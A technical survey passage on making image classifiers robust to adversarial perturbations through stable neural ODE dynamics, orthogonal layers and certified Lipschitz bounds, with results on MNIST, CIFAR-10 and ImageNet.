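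An outer calculation then finds m*, the smallest minimum slope for which ν is still at most zero. One example in the paper is the matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (2, −3). If every slope is 1, ν is −0.92 and all gaps shrink. If slopes can vary between m and 1, the worst case has slope m in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and ν reaches zero at m* ≈ 0.202. Some gaps may therefore grow if the activation's slope can fall to 0.1.

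Guglielmi and colleagues fix this by subtracting the same number from every diagonal entry of A, which adds damping. In this example, the required shift is about 0.86 by hand calculation. They check the matrix after every training update and shift it in small steps until m* is no higher than the activation's actual minimum slope, which they set at 0.1.

This makes the ODE block non-expansive by construction if the search finds the true worst case. A gradient search can stop at a combination of slopes that is only locally the worst. For one 3 × 3 matrix with slopes between 0.2 and 1, Guglielmi and colleagues list three such combinations, with ν values of 1.14, 0.88 and 0.82. Stopping at the last would imply that a gap grows by at most a factor of 2.3 by T = 1, when the correct bound is 3.1.

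The experiments tested the method on MNIST. The classifier had a linear layer from 784 pixels to 64 features, an ODE block solved with Euler steps of size 0.05, and a final linear layer. The only attack was single-step FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget.

| ODE block | Natural (%) | FGSM, 0.02 (%) | FGSM, 0.04 (%) | FGSM, 0.06 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 97.07 | 89.27 | 65.59 | 34.30 |
| Shifted | 96.84 | 91.88 | 80.49 | 57.69 |
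| Gradient flow | 93.21 | 81.96 | 63.81 | 35.65 |

Shifting the matrix raises accuracy by 23 points at the largest attack budget and lowers natural accuracy by 0.2 points. The gradient-flow block is also non-expansive, yet it does no better than the unconstrained block under attack and loses 4 points on clean images. (Guglielmi and colleagues call this block antisymmetric, but its equation is −Aᵀσ(Ax + b).) A guarantee for the ODE block is therefore weak evidence of the classifier's robustness when the linear layers around the block are unconstrained.

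The shifted network's result doesn't seem to depend on a particular solver setting. When Guglielmi and colleagues raised the Euler step from 0.01 to 0.33, natural accuracy fell from 97.0% to 94.7%, while accuracy under the largest attack budget rose from 58.8% to 63.5%.

### The smallest change to the weights

A uniform shift damps every direction, including those in which gaps were already shrinking. Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that the symmetric part of A has eigenvalues 5, 1 and −2, so ν = 5. To lower ν to 2, a uniform shift must subtract 3 from all three eigenvalues, but lowering only the first is enough. The uniform shift has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of 5.2, compared with 3 for the selective change.

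De Marinis and colleagues look for the smallest change that brings ν to a chosen value when the slopes can vary. An inner search finds the change of a given size that lowers ν most, and an outer search uses Newton's method to find the smallest size that reaches the target. The target can be positive, so the block may expand gaps by a limited amount.

They apply the method in stages:

- They train an ordinary classifier without constraints.
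- They change the ODE block's matrix A to reach the target ν, then freeze it.
- They retrain the remaining parameters. The layers before the block keep the norms they had after the first training, and the final layer has norm 1.

This doubles the training time. The search takes a few seconds for a 64 × 64 matrix but several minutes for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

Fixing the norms limits amplification across the whole network, not just in the ODE block, although the early layers can keep large norms. The improvement may therefore come partly from the limit on the final layer. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of changing A.

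De Marinis and colleagues used only single-step attacks, FGSM for ℓ∞ budgets and the fast gradient method for ℓ2 budgets. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under FGSM.

| Data | Budget (ℓ∞) | Unconstrained, natural / attacked (%) | Adjusted, natural / attacked (%) | Gradient flow, natural / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 97.67 / 49.54 | 97.72 / 83.71 | 90.20 / 74.51 |
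| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 88.24 / 41.97 | 88.44 / 65.11 | 83.32 / 62.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 74.62 / 32.11 | 76.23 / 47.27 | 75.15 / 41.03 |
| SVHN | 0.012 | 91.73 / 28.20 | 92.18 / 53.25 | 90.71 / 47.86 |

The adjusted networks gain 15 to 34 percentage points of accuracy under attack without losing natural accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 attack limit is very small. It is 0.006, or about 1.5 of the 255 brightness levels, a fifth of the limit Huang and colleagues used against SONet. Even at that level, the adjusted network misclassifies more than half of the images. Under an ℓ2 attack of length 0.21, its accuracy was 47.97%, compared with 33.39% for the unconstrained network.

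De Marinis and colleagues also choose ν in a way that makes the results look better than a single network's would. They pick the best ν separately for each attack strength, using cross-validation that trains the network on three quarters of the training data and tests it on the rest, so the natural and attacked figures in one row can come from networks with different values of ν. Someone deploying a classifier would have to choose one value before knowing the attack.

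The size of the weight change may not matter much in itself. De Marinis and colleagues also tried changing only the diagonal of A, which usually requires a larger change to reach the same ν. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.06, this version kept 53.01% accuracy, compared with 43.96% for the unrestricted one. Staying close to the original matrix has no obvious benefit, since the other layers are retrained after the change.

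The gradient-flow block scored 74.51% here, compared with 35.65% in the earlier MNIST test at the same budget. De Marinis and colleagues don't say whether they also limited the outer layers in this comparison network. If they did, that would be a natural explanation for the improvement.

### Penalties that encourage contraction

*Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) adds a penalty to the training loss instead of correcting the weights. The most general version calculates the Jacobian of f at the states that the training images pass through, and penalises any state where the gap between nearby trajectories doesn't shrink at a chosen rate. The result is only local, because a perturbed image can reach states that no training image visited.

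For the layer σ(Wx + b), they also derive a condition on the weights that guarantees contraction everywhere. If the slopes of σ lie between a and c, with a above zero, gaps shrink when every diagonal entry of W is negative and satisfies

2a·|Wᵢᵢ| > c · Σⱼ (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|), with the sum over all j ≠ i

This is much quicker to check than the worst combination of slopes, but stricter than necessary. For the skew-symmetric matrix with rows (0, −4) and (4, 0) and slopes between 0.1 and 1, the condition requires damping of more than 40, while the exact calculation gives a minimum of about 5.7.

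Convolutions need another shortcut because W is so large. For an image of 32 × 32 pixels with 64 channels, W would have 65,536 rows and columns, or about 4.3 billion entries, whereas a 3 × 3 convolution between those channels has only 36,864 weights. Zakwan and colleagues can penalise the filters without building W, because each diagonal entry of W equals the central weight of a filter that maps a channel to itself, and sums of absolute filter weights bound the absolute row and column sums of W.

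The penalty encourages contraction but doesn't guarantee it, because some violations can remain if they lower the classification loss. Zakwan and colleagues also describe a version that guarantees contraction by calculating the diagonal entries from the other weights so that the condition always holds. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they report that the penalties raised average accuracy by up to 34% on noisy images and up to 30% under adversarial attack, relative to an ordinary neural ODE. Both datasets are easier than CIFAR-10.

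*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* instead adds a penalty on the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring solutions separate. With Euler's method, each step multiplies a tiny gap between solutions by the matrix I + h·J, where h is the step size and J is the Jacobian at the current state. The exponent is calculated from the largest factor by which the product of these matrices stretches a vector.

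The penalty discourages exponents far from zero early in the motion. This limit saves computation, because the exponents already contain derivatives and training has to differentiate them again. This method also encourages a property without guaranteeing it. The paper demonstrates it on two-dimensional toy data, which makes the exponents easy to plot but leaves open how well it would work on images.

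In the plots, large exponents form a ridge along the boundary between the classes. The earlier equation dx/dt = x − x³, with its stable equilibria at −1 and 1, has the same pattern. At T = 5, the exponent is 1 for a solution starting at the boundary, x = 0, and about −1.6 for one starting at 0.5. The output is very sensitive to small changes in inputs near the boundary, but not to small changes in most other inputs. The average exponent over the training images can therefore be low even when exponents are large near the boundary, the region that matters most to an attacker.

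### Contraction in ℓ∞

All of these methods measure distance in ℓ2, so a gradient-flow layer, like a rotation, can still enlarge a perturbation in ℓ∞. If A has the single row (1, 2) and σ leaves its input unchanged, a perturbation of (1, −1) moves towards (1.2, −0.6). Its Euclidean length falls from 1.41 to 1.34, but its largest coordinate grows by 20%. With 3,072 coordinates, a gradient-flow layer of this kind can enlarge the largest coordinate up to 28-fold.

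Sherry and colleagues acknowledge that their framework depends on the Euclidean norm, and they tested their network only with ℓ2 attacks. Guglielmi and colleagues ran an ℓ∞ attack on a network with an ℓ2 guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover the robustness they measured.

For the layer σ(Wx + b), gaps shrink in ℓ∞ if W meets SODEF's row condition, which requires each diagonal entry to be negative and larger in absolute value than the other entries in its row combined. The activation's slope multiplies a whole row of the Jacobian, so it affects how fast gaps shrink but can't make them grow. The matrix with rows (−2, 1) and (2, −3) meets the condition, since both rows add up to −1, so gaps shrink in ℓ∞ for every strictly increasing activation. In ℓ2, the same matrix needed slopes of at least 0.202. SODEF's penalty encourages the condition only at the features of the training images,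 whereas here it holds at every state.

In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates, the condition applies to columns instead of rows. Slopes from different coordinates then appear in the same sum, so the guarantee again depends on the range of those slopes.

The row condition also agrees with Kuang and Lin's result for two-dimensional rotations, which requires the damping to exceed the speed of rotation. The condition is severe because it rules out any layer in which the coordinates influence each other more strongly than they decay. None of the classifiers in this section was designed for ℓ∞ contraction, so their results don't show how much accuracy a classifier designed for it would lose.

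### The price of shrinking every distance

Contraction also pulls the features of different classes together, which affects training. Suppose the features of a cat image and a dog image enter the ODE block 5 units apart, and the final layer has norm 1, as in De Marinis and colleagues' networks. If the block is non-expansive, the correct class cannot lead the other by more than 5/√2 ≈ 3.5 points on both images. With ν = −2 and T = 1, the block shrinks the distance to at most 0.68, which lowers the limit on the lead to 0.48.

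Softmax turns a lead of 3.5 into odds of about 97 to 3 between the two classes, but a lead of 0.48 into only 62 to 38. The label is correct in both cases, but the cross-entropy loss still falls as the lead grows, so training tends to enlarge the distances before or after the block, which can undo the contraction. A hinge loss with a margin of 0.1, as in Sherry and colleagues' experiment, reduces this effect because it requires only a small lead.

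De Marinis and colleagues prefer a moderately positive ν to limit the loss of accuracy, and their cross-validation results support this choice. Higher values of ν gave better accuracy on clean images, while lower values did better under stronger attacks. The best value also differed between datasets.

On MNIST, the gradient-flow block lowered natural accuracy from 97.67% to 90.20%, and the uniform shift lowered it to 91.01%. Under FGSM at 0.06, the shifted network scored 75.32%, 8 points lower than the network with the more selective change. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-flow block did not reduce natural accuracy, probably because the three convolutions before it could largely separate the classes.

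## How much robustness can be proved without adversarial training?

The guarantees for non-expansive and contractive dynamics mostly cover only the ODE block, so researchers had to attack the complete classifiers to test their robustness. A certificate needs a bound on the whole network, from the pixels to the class scores. Skew-symmetric matrices can help provide one, but in a different place from where SONet uses them.

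### From a lead in the scores to a certified radius

Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the whole network in ℓ2. A perturbation of length r changes the vector of class scores by a length of at most L·r. The most damaging change of that length takes L·r/√2 from the top score and adds the same amount to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by √2·L·r. If the lead is m, the label can't change as long as

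r < m / (√2 · L)

With m = 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.354. The usual test radius for such networks is 36/255, or about 0.141. With the same L, a lead of m = 0.2 is enough to certify it.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that once L is known, computing both the label and its certified radius takes only a single forward pass. They also point out that the certificate proves the label is stable, not correct, so a network that confidently calls a cat a dog can have a large certified radius. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the result for other norms. In ℓ∞, the radius is m/(2L), with L also measured in ℓ∞.

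A lead has to be judged relative to L, because scaling up the scores raises both by the same factor. Brau and colleagues plot the lead around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56. The lead is 10.2 at the image itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A network with L = 1 has a much smaller lead on the same image, but its certified radius is 0.24.

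Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant. The simplest upper bound on it is the product of the layers' constants, which grows quickly with depth. If each of 40 layers can stretch a distance by 2.1, the bound is about 8 × 10¹², and a lead of 0.5 certifies a radius of only 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Most designs therefore give every layer a constant of 1.

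Dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor would prevent it from lengthening any vector, but the matrix would then shrink vectors in most directions, and after many layers little of the gradient would be left for training. An orthogonal matrix avoids this problem because it preserves the length of every vector.

### Skew-symmetric matrices that do give a certificate

*Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses the orthogonal matrix exp(A) as a layer. Multiplying the initial state by exp(A) gives the exact solution of dx/dt = Ax at time 1. This rotates the state, and a separate activation function then acts on the result.

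A skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), unlike SONet, keeps the activation outside the differential equation, so the activation's slopes don't affect the rotation. The rotation preserves distances, so if the activation never increases them, the two steps together have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever the trained weights are.

Singla and Feizi construct a skew-symmetric convolution by taking any filter and subtracting its convolution transpose. With one channel, the transpose is the filter flipped in both directions. A one-dimensional filter (a, b, c) therefore becomes (a − c, 0, c − a), which computes a multiple of the difference between each pixel's two neighbours. With several channels, the transpose also swaps the input and output channels. They prove that this construction produces every convolution filter whose matrix is skew-symmetric, and no others.

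Calculating the exponential of such a large matrix directly would be impractical, so the layer adds up the first terms of the series

x + Ax + A²x/2 + A³x/6 + …

Each new term needs one more convolution. Rotating the point (1, 0) by one radian shows the effect of stopping early.

| Number of terms | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 1.118 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.833) | 0.972 |
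| 5 | (0.542, 0.833) | 0.994 |
| 6 | (0.542, 0.842) | 1.001 |
| All | (0.540, 0.841) | 1 |

Two terms give one Euler step of size 1, and five terms give one RK4 step. SOC is therefore a high-order, fixed-step solver applied to a linear equation. The number of terms doesn't depend on the image, so an attacker can't influence it.

Singla and Feizi prove that with k terms the error is at most ‖A‖ᵏ/k!, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. They rescale the filters to keep this factor below 2.1, and in trained networks it stayed below 1.8. At a factor of 1.8, the error is at most 0.047 with the 6 terms they use in training and 0.0000024 with the 12 they use in testing. Even at the guaranteed limit of 2.1, twenty layers with 12 terms each could raise L to at most about 1.0003.

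The limit on ‖A‖ restricts the layer less than it might seem to. A rotation by 7π/3 has the same result as one by π/3, and similarly any skew-symmetric matrix can be replaced by one with ‖A‖ ≤ π and the same exponential. The layer still can't represent every orthogonal convolution, because the replacement may not be a convolution with a small filter and the limit of 2.1 is lower than π.

### Activations and changes of size

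ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it sets every negative value to zero and blocks the gradient there. SOC networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts the features in pairs and puts the larger one first, so (3, 5) and (5, 3) both become (5, 3). For any one input, MaxMin only reorders the features, so it preserves the gradient's length during backpropagation. It is still nonlinear, and it can map different inputs to the same output, as in this example.

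The network also has to shrink the image and change the number of channels. It does this by rearranging each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels (which preserves distances), adding channels filled with zeros, or dropping channels. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the version with 20 convolution layers had a natural accuracy of 76.43% and a certified accuracy of 61.92% at 36/255. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 43.07% and 29.18%. A 40-layer version did worse on CIFAR-10 (71.63% and 54.36%), but still did much better than a 40-layer network with BCOP, an earlier orthogonal convolution (60.17% and 38.87%).

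The low natural accuracy seems to come mostly from extending the Lipschitz constraint to the whole network, rather than from the orthogonal convolutions. When Singla and Feizi put SOC layers into an ordinary ResNet-18, it reached 94.24%, compared with 95.10% for standard convolutions. But a residual block adds its input to its output, which can double a distance even if the convolutions preserve it, so this ResNet has no useful certificate.

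SOC is also slow. A ResNet-50 with SOC layers took 585 seconds per training epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 39 for the standard version. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) identifies SOC's repeated convolutions as its drawback and proposes a faster way to compute the gradient.

### The Cayley transform

Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, turn a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one without a series:

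Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

The inverse always exists because the eigenvalues of A are imaginary or zero, so those of I + A can't be zero. If A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), Q rotates the plane by an angle of 2·arctan(a), which is 90 degrees when a = 1. As a grows, the angle approaches 180 degrees but never reaches it, so the transform misses the orthogonal matrices that have an eigenvalue of −1.

The Cayley transform also corresponds to a numerical solver, the implicit midpoint rule, which computes each step from the average of the old and new states. One step of size 2 for dx/dt = −Ax gives exactly Q. Unlike Euler's method, the midpoint rule preserves the length of a rotating state at any step size, but each step requires solving a system of equations.

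For an image of 32 × 32 pixels with 64 channels, that system has 65,536 unknowns. Trockman and Kolter simplify it with a Fourier transform, which splits the convolution into 1,024 separate matrices, one per frequency, each with 64 rows and columns. They invert these small matrices and transform the result back. The method requires convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image, and it takes much more computation than an ordinary convolution.

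### A gradient-flow step as a layer

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build on the non-expansive gradient flow described earlier. Their convex potential layer (CPL) is one Euler step of this flow:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b)

For an activation with slopes between 0 and 1, this is the largest step size that keeps Euler's method non-expansive. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, as with SOC and the Cayley transform, but unlike them the layer includes its activation and has the form of a residual block.

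The guarantee depends on ‖W‖, which Meunier and colleagues estimate with the power method, using one iteration per training step and 100 before testing. If the estimate were 1% too low, the step would be 2% too long, and a gap could grow by 4% per layer in the worst direction, which could more than double it over 20 layers. The 100 iterations before testing therefore matter for the proof as well as for accuracy.

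### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies on most benchmarks in its comparison. Its network uses skew symmetry to update the weights, not to build the layers. The weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, so they stay orthogonal up to a small error. Because each update is small, three terms of the exponential's power series are often enough. At the end of every epoch, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

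Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Hu and colleagues use shifts because they prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. The activation takes the absolute value of some features and leaves the others unchanged.

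The next table shows CIFAR-10 results from their comparison. BRONet (2025) builds its orthogonal layers from reflections, and AOL (2022) rescales its weights until the layers are almost orthogonal. "Generated data" means that the training set also included new images, resembling the originals, made by a diffusion model.

| Network | Generated data | Natural (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 72/255 (%) | Certified, 108/255 (%) |
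|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | No | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC, 20 layers | No | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| CPL | No | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| SOC, larger network | Yes | 86.6 | 78.2 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, larger network | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

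The method of making layers orthogonal matters less than these rows suggest. With generated data and networks of similar size, seven methods had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. SOC improved from 62.6% to 78.2% with the same kind of layer, because of more data, a larger network and better training.

More data can't raise these figures indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 5% each time the training set doubles. Larger networks also need the extra data. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without it, natural accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell.

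Accuracy is lower on datasets with more classes. At a radius of 36/255, the best LipNeXt networks had a certified accuracy of 55.2% on CIFAR-100 (63.6% natural), 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet (45.5% natural) and 41.2% on ImageNet (57.0% natural). The ImageNet network has two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1. Its certified accuracy was 22.4% and its natural accuracy was 41.0%.

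A radius of 1 is common in work on randomised smoothing, another way to certify a classifier. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the labels the network predicts for them. It works with any network, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and each image needs many forward passes.

### Training for a wide lead

A network with L = 1 trained on unmodified images can still have almost no certified robustness, because ordinary training doesn't require the correct class's score to lead by 0.2. Researchers therefore build the test radius ε into the loss. One version subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy.

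Suppose an image of a cat scores 1.0 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog". At ε = 36/255, the loss uses 0.8 instead of 1.0 for "cat", which reduces the lead to 0.1. The Lipschitz bound guarantees at least this lead after any perturbation of size at most ε, so the image is already certified. Because the loss uses the reduced lead, it keeps pushing the scores apart anyway.

This training uses unmodified images and no attack, but its loss already reflects the worst case that the bound permits, so it is no longer natural training in the full sense. LipNeXt uses one such loss, EMMA, which adjusts the required lead to the strongest rival class. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained for radii up to 1.5 times the test radius. Trockman and Kolter's Cayley networks use a hinge loss, which penalises any lead smaller than required.

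The method needs less computation than adversarial training because it gets the worst case from a formula instead of repeated gradient steps. It also sets a stricter target, because the formula covers all perturbations, including many that the network may not be vulnerable to, whereas an attack shows only how far one perturbation reduces the lead.

### Tracking a set of inputs through an adaptive solver

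None of the networks in the table integrates a nonlinear differential equation with an adaptive-step solver. A certificate for a neural ODE that uses such a solver must also account for how the step sizes vary with the input. An ordinary adaptive-step solver can use any step size in a continuous range, so there are infinitely many possible sequences of steps.

Zeqiri and colleagues avoid this in GAINS, a system for training and certifying neural ODEs. In their restricted solver, described earlier, the fixed factor for changing the step size is a whole number α. The solver compares the error estimate, scaled so that 1 is the tolerance, with two thresholds:

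- If the estimate is at most α⁻ᵖ, where p is the order of the solver, the next step is α times as long.
- If it lies between α⁻ᵖ and 1, the step size stays the same.
- If it is above 1, the solver rejects the step and tries again with one that is α times shorter.

With α = 2 and p = 5, the error estimate must be at most 1/32 before the step doubles. The first step size is an average from training, so it doesn't depend on the image. If an ordinary solver wouldn't change its step by more than a factor of α at once, the restricted solver takes at most α times as many steps.

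GAINS then tracks a set of inputs at once. Suppose the block runs from time 0 to 1 and starts with a step of 1/2. If the error estimate lies between 0.6 and 1.3 for the images within the budget, the solver may accept the step for some of them and reject it for others. GAINS tracks both cases. If the step is accepted, the solver continues from time 1/2 with a step of 1/2, and if it is rejected, the solver tries again from time 0 with a step of 1/4.

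The number of possible sequences of solver steps grows exponentially with the integration time. But many sequences reach the same time with the same step size, and GAINS merges these into one graph node with a range that covers all their states. The number of solver steps it has to consider then grows only slightly faster than the square of the integration time.

The simplest way to follow a set is to store a lower and an upper limit for each number, but this can hide the stability of the equation. For dx/dt = −x, with a starting value between 0.9 and 1.1, one Euler step of 0.5 gives x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated and gives 0.35 to 0.65. The calculated range has grown by half, although the true range has halved. After a second step, the calculated range is nine times as wide as the true one.

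GAINS therefore also uses linear bounds, which express each number in terms of the block's input, so that x and −0.5x can cancel. Where several paths meet, it combines their linear bounds into one that is valid for all of them. Final certification uses whichever method gives the tighter limit, but training uses the simple intervals along a sample of the paths.

### What GAINS certifies

Zeqiri and colleagues tested small classifiers with two convolution layers and an ODE block. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured on the first 1,000 test images. All budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. The GAINS rows also list the budget used in training.

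| Data and training | Natural (%) | Test budget | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, natural | 98.8 | 0.1 | 23.2 | 0 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 99.2 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 0 |
| MNIST, GAINS at 0.11 | 95.5 | 0.1 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| MNIST, GAINS at 0.22 | 91.8 | 0.2 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, natural | 88.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 80.9 | 0.1 | 70.2 | 0 |
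| Fashion-MNIST, GAINS at 0.11 | 75.1 | 0.1 | 65.7 | 62.5 |

The adversarially trained networks have zero certified accuracy because the calculated ranges become too wide, not because attacks succeed on every image. Certification works only when training also keeps those ranges narrow. GAINS does this by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss within the budget, so its networks are not naturally trained either.

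This training gives up some accuracy under attack so that more robustness can be proved. At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the GAINS network scores 4 points less under attack than the adversarially trained one. However, its true robust accuracy is proved to lie between 89.0% and 91.5%, while the bounds for the adversarially trained network are 0% and 95.4%.

### Certifying that a state can't leave its class

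*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) certifies neural ODEs without following solutions over time. It uses forward invariance, which means that a solution can never leave a certain region once it enters. Proving this only requires showing that the motion points inwards everywhere on the region's boundary.

The classifier's state η holds one non-negative number per class, and the numbers add up to 1. Every image starts from the same state, with 0.1 for each of ten classes. The image x enters through the equation dη/dt = f(η, x), so an attacker can change the motion but not the starting point. The region for class y contains all states in which y has the largest number, and on its boundary y ties with another class. Since the starting state is a tie between all classes, the motion there determines which region the state enters.

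The condition uses the function V = 1 − (η_y − the largest other number), which equals 1 on the boundary and falls as the correct class pulls ahead. To allow for perturbations of length up to ε, V must fall on the whole boundary at a rate of at least

ε · L_V · L_f

Here L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, which is √2, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the image, which orthogonal layers make equal to 1. For ε = 0.141, the correct class's lead must therefore grow at a rate of at least 0.2 wherever there is a tie. No perturbation of size at most ε can then reverse that growth. An ordinary network with L = 1 needs a lead of 0.2 at ε = 36/255 because the same argument applies, with a score in place of a velocity.

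The boundary contains infinitely many states, so FI-ODE checks the condition on a regular grid and uses the Lipschitz constants to bound how much the motion can change between grid points. The condition must hold at each grid point by a large enough margin to guarantee that it also holds at the surrounding boundary states. This proof applies to the exact equation, whereas GAINS bounds what the solver computes, so FI-ODE also needs solver steps accurate enough not to carry the state across a boundary.

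On MNIST, FI-ODE had a natural accuracy of 99.35% and a certified accuracy of 95.75% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. GAINS had a certified accuracy of 89.0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which covers a much larger set of changes, since altering all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 2.8.

The CIFAR-10 results, at a radius of 0.141, show that the Lyapunov loss and adaptive sampling both matter. The loss penalises states in which the Lyapunov function V doesn't fall fast enough, and adaptive sampling concentrates training on the states needed for the proof.

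| Version | Natural (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the Lyapunov loss | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| Lyapunov loss and Lipschitz limit | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| Lyapunov loss and adaptive sampling | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| All three | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

Without the Lipschitz limit, the network is most accurate on clean images and under attack, but none of its predictions can be certified. Adding the limit lowers accuracy under attack by 7 points and raises certified accuracy from 0% to 42%. The Lyapunov loss adds about 25 points of certified accuracy, and adaptive sampling adds less than one.

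FI-ODE comes closer to natural training than GAINS does, because its loss uses unmodified images and doesn't calculate a worst case over perturbations of them. The loss does require the state to move towards the correct class somewhat faster than necessary, much as a margin loss requires the correct class to outscore the others by a set amount.

At nearly the same radius, the 20-layer SOC network certifies about 62% of CIFAR-10 images, 20 points more than FI-ODE, although its natural accuracy is 2 points lower. Both networks use orthogonal layers to limit L, and FI-ODE's nonlinear differential equation gives it no visible advantage in certified accuracy.

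### Small radii and the cost in accuracy

Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one colour value of a single pixel by 36 brightness levels, or every value in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.65 levels. The usual ℓ∞ budget allows a change of about 8 levels to every value, so the certificates in the table prove very little about ℓ∞ attacks. GAINS does certify ℓ∞ budgets, but only for small greyscale images of digits and clothing.

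Accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. Tripling the radius from 36/255 to 108/255 lowers the best LipNeXt network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.7% to 55.8%. On ImageNet, training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 also lowers natural accuracy by 16 points.

A Lipschitz limit doesn't by itself force a classifier to make more mistakes. For two classes, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a score with L = 1 that gives every image the same label as the original classifier. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that residual networks with L = 1 and ReLU activations can approximate any single-output function with L = 1 on a bounded set. The difficulty is finding a boundary that separates the classes and stays far from the images. The large gains from generated data suggest that a shortage of training images is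 part of the problem.

Attention layers, which most large current models use, have an unbounded Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input. Researchers have designed replacements with a bounded constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no network using them that has certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

The software that issues a certificate can also be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, an earlier certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although there were more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificate allowed. Stopping a power-method estimate too early can also make the certified radius too large. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with 16-bit numbers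 to save time, so its guarantee also depends on how close the matrices stay to orthogonal under rounding.

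## How do stable architectures compare with adversarial training, and do the two combine?

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and has a natural accuracy of 93.68%. The naturally trained stable networks described so far don't match this robust accuracy even under weaker attacks. The closest was a large SOBlock network that kept 71.20% accuracy under PGD-20, though misleading gradients probably inflated that figure.

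### The current benchmark

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading network, a WideResNet-94-16, which is a ResNet with 94 layers and 16 times the usual number of channels. The 82-layer version has 316 million parameters. They used TRADES with β = 5, made the adversarial images with ten steps of PGD, and added 300 million generated images to the training data. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

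The table shows how scores on RobustBench have risen since 2018.

| Network | Training | Generated images | Natural (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | Natural | None | 94.78 | 0 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD (2018) | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES (2019) | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Adversarial (2023) | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | TRADES (2024) | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 |
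| WideResNet-94-16 | TRADES (2024) | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

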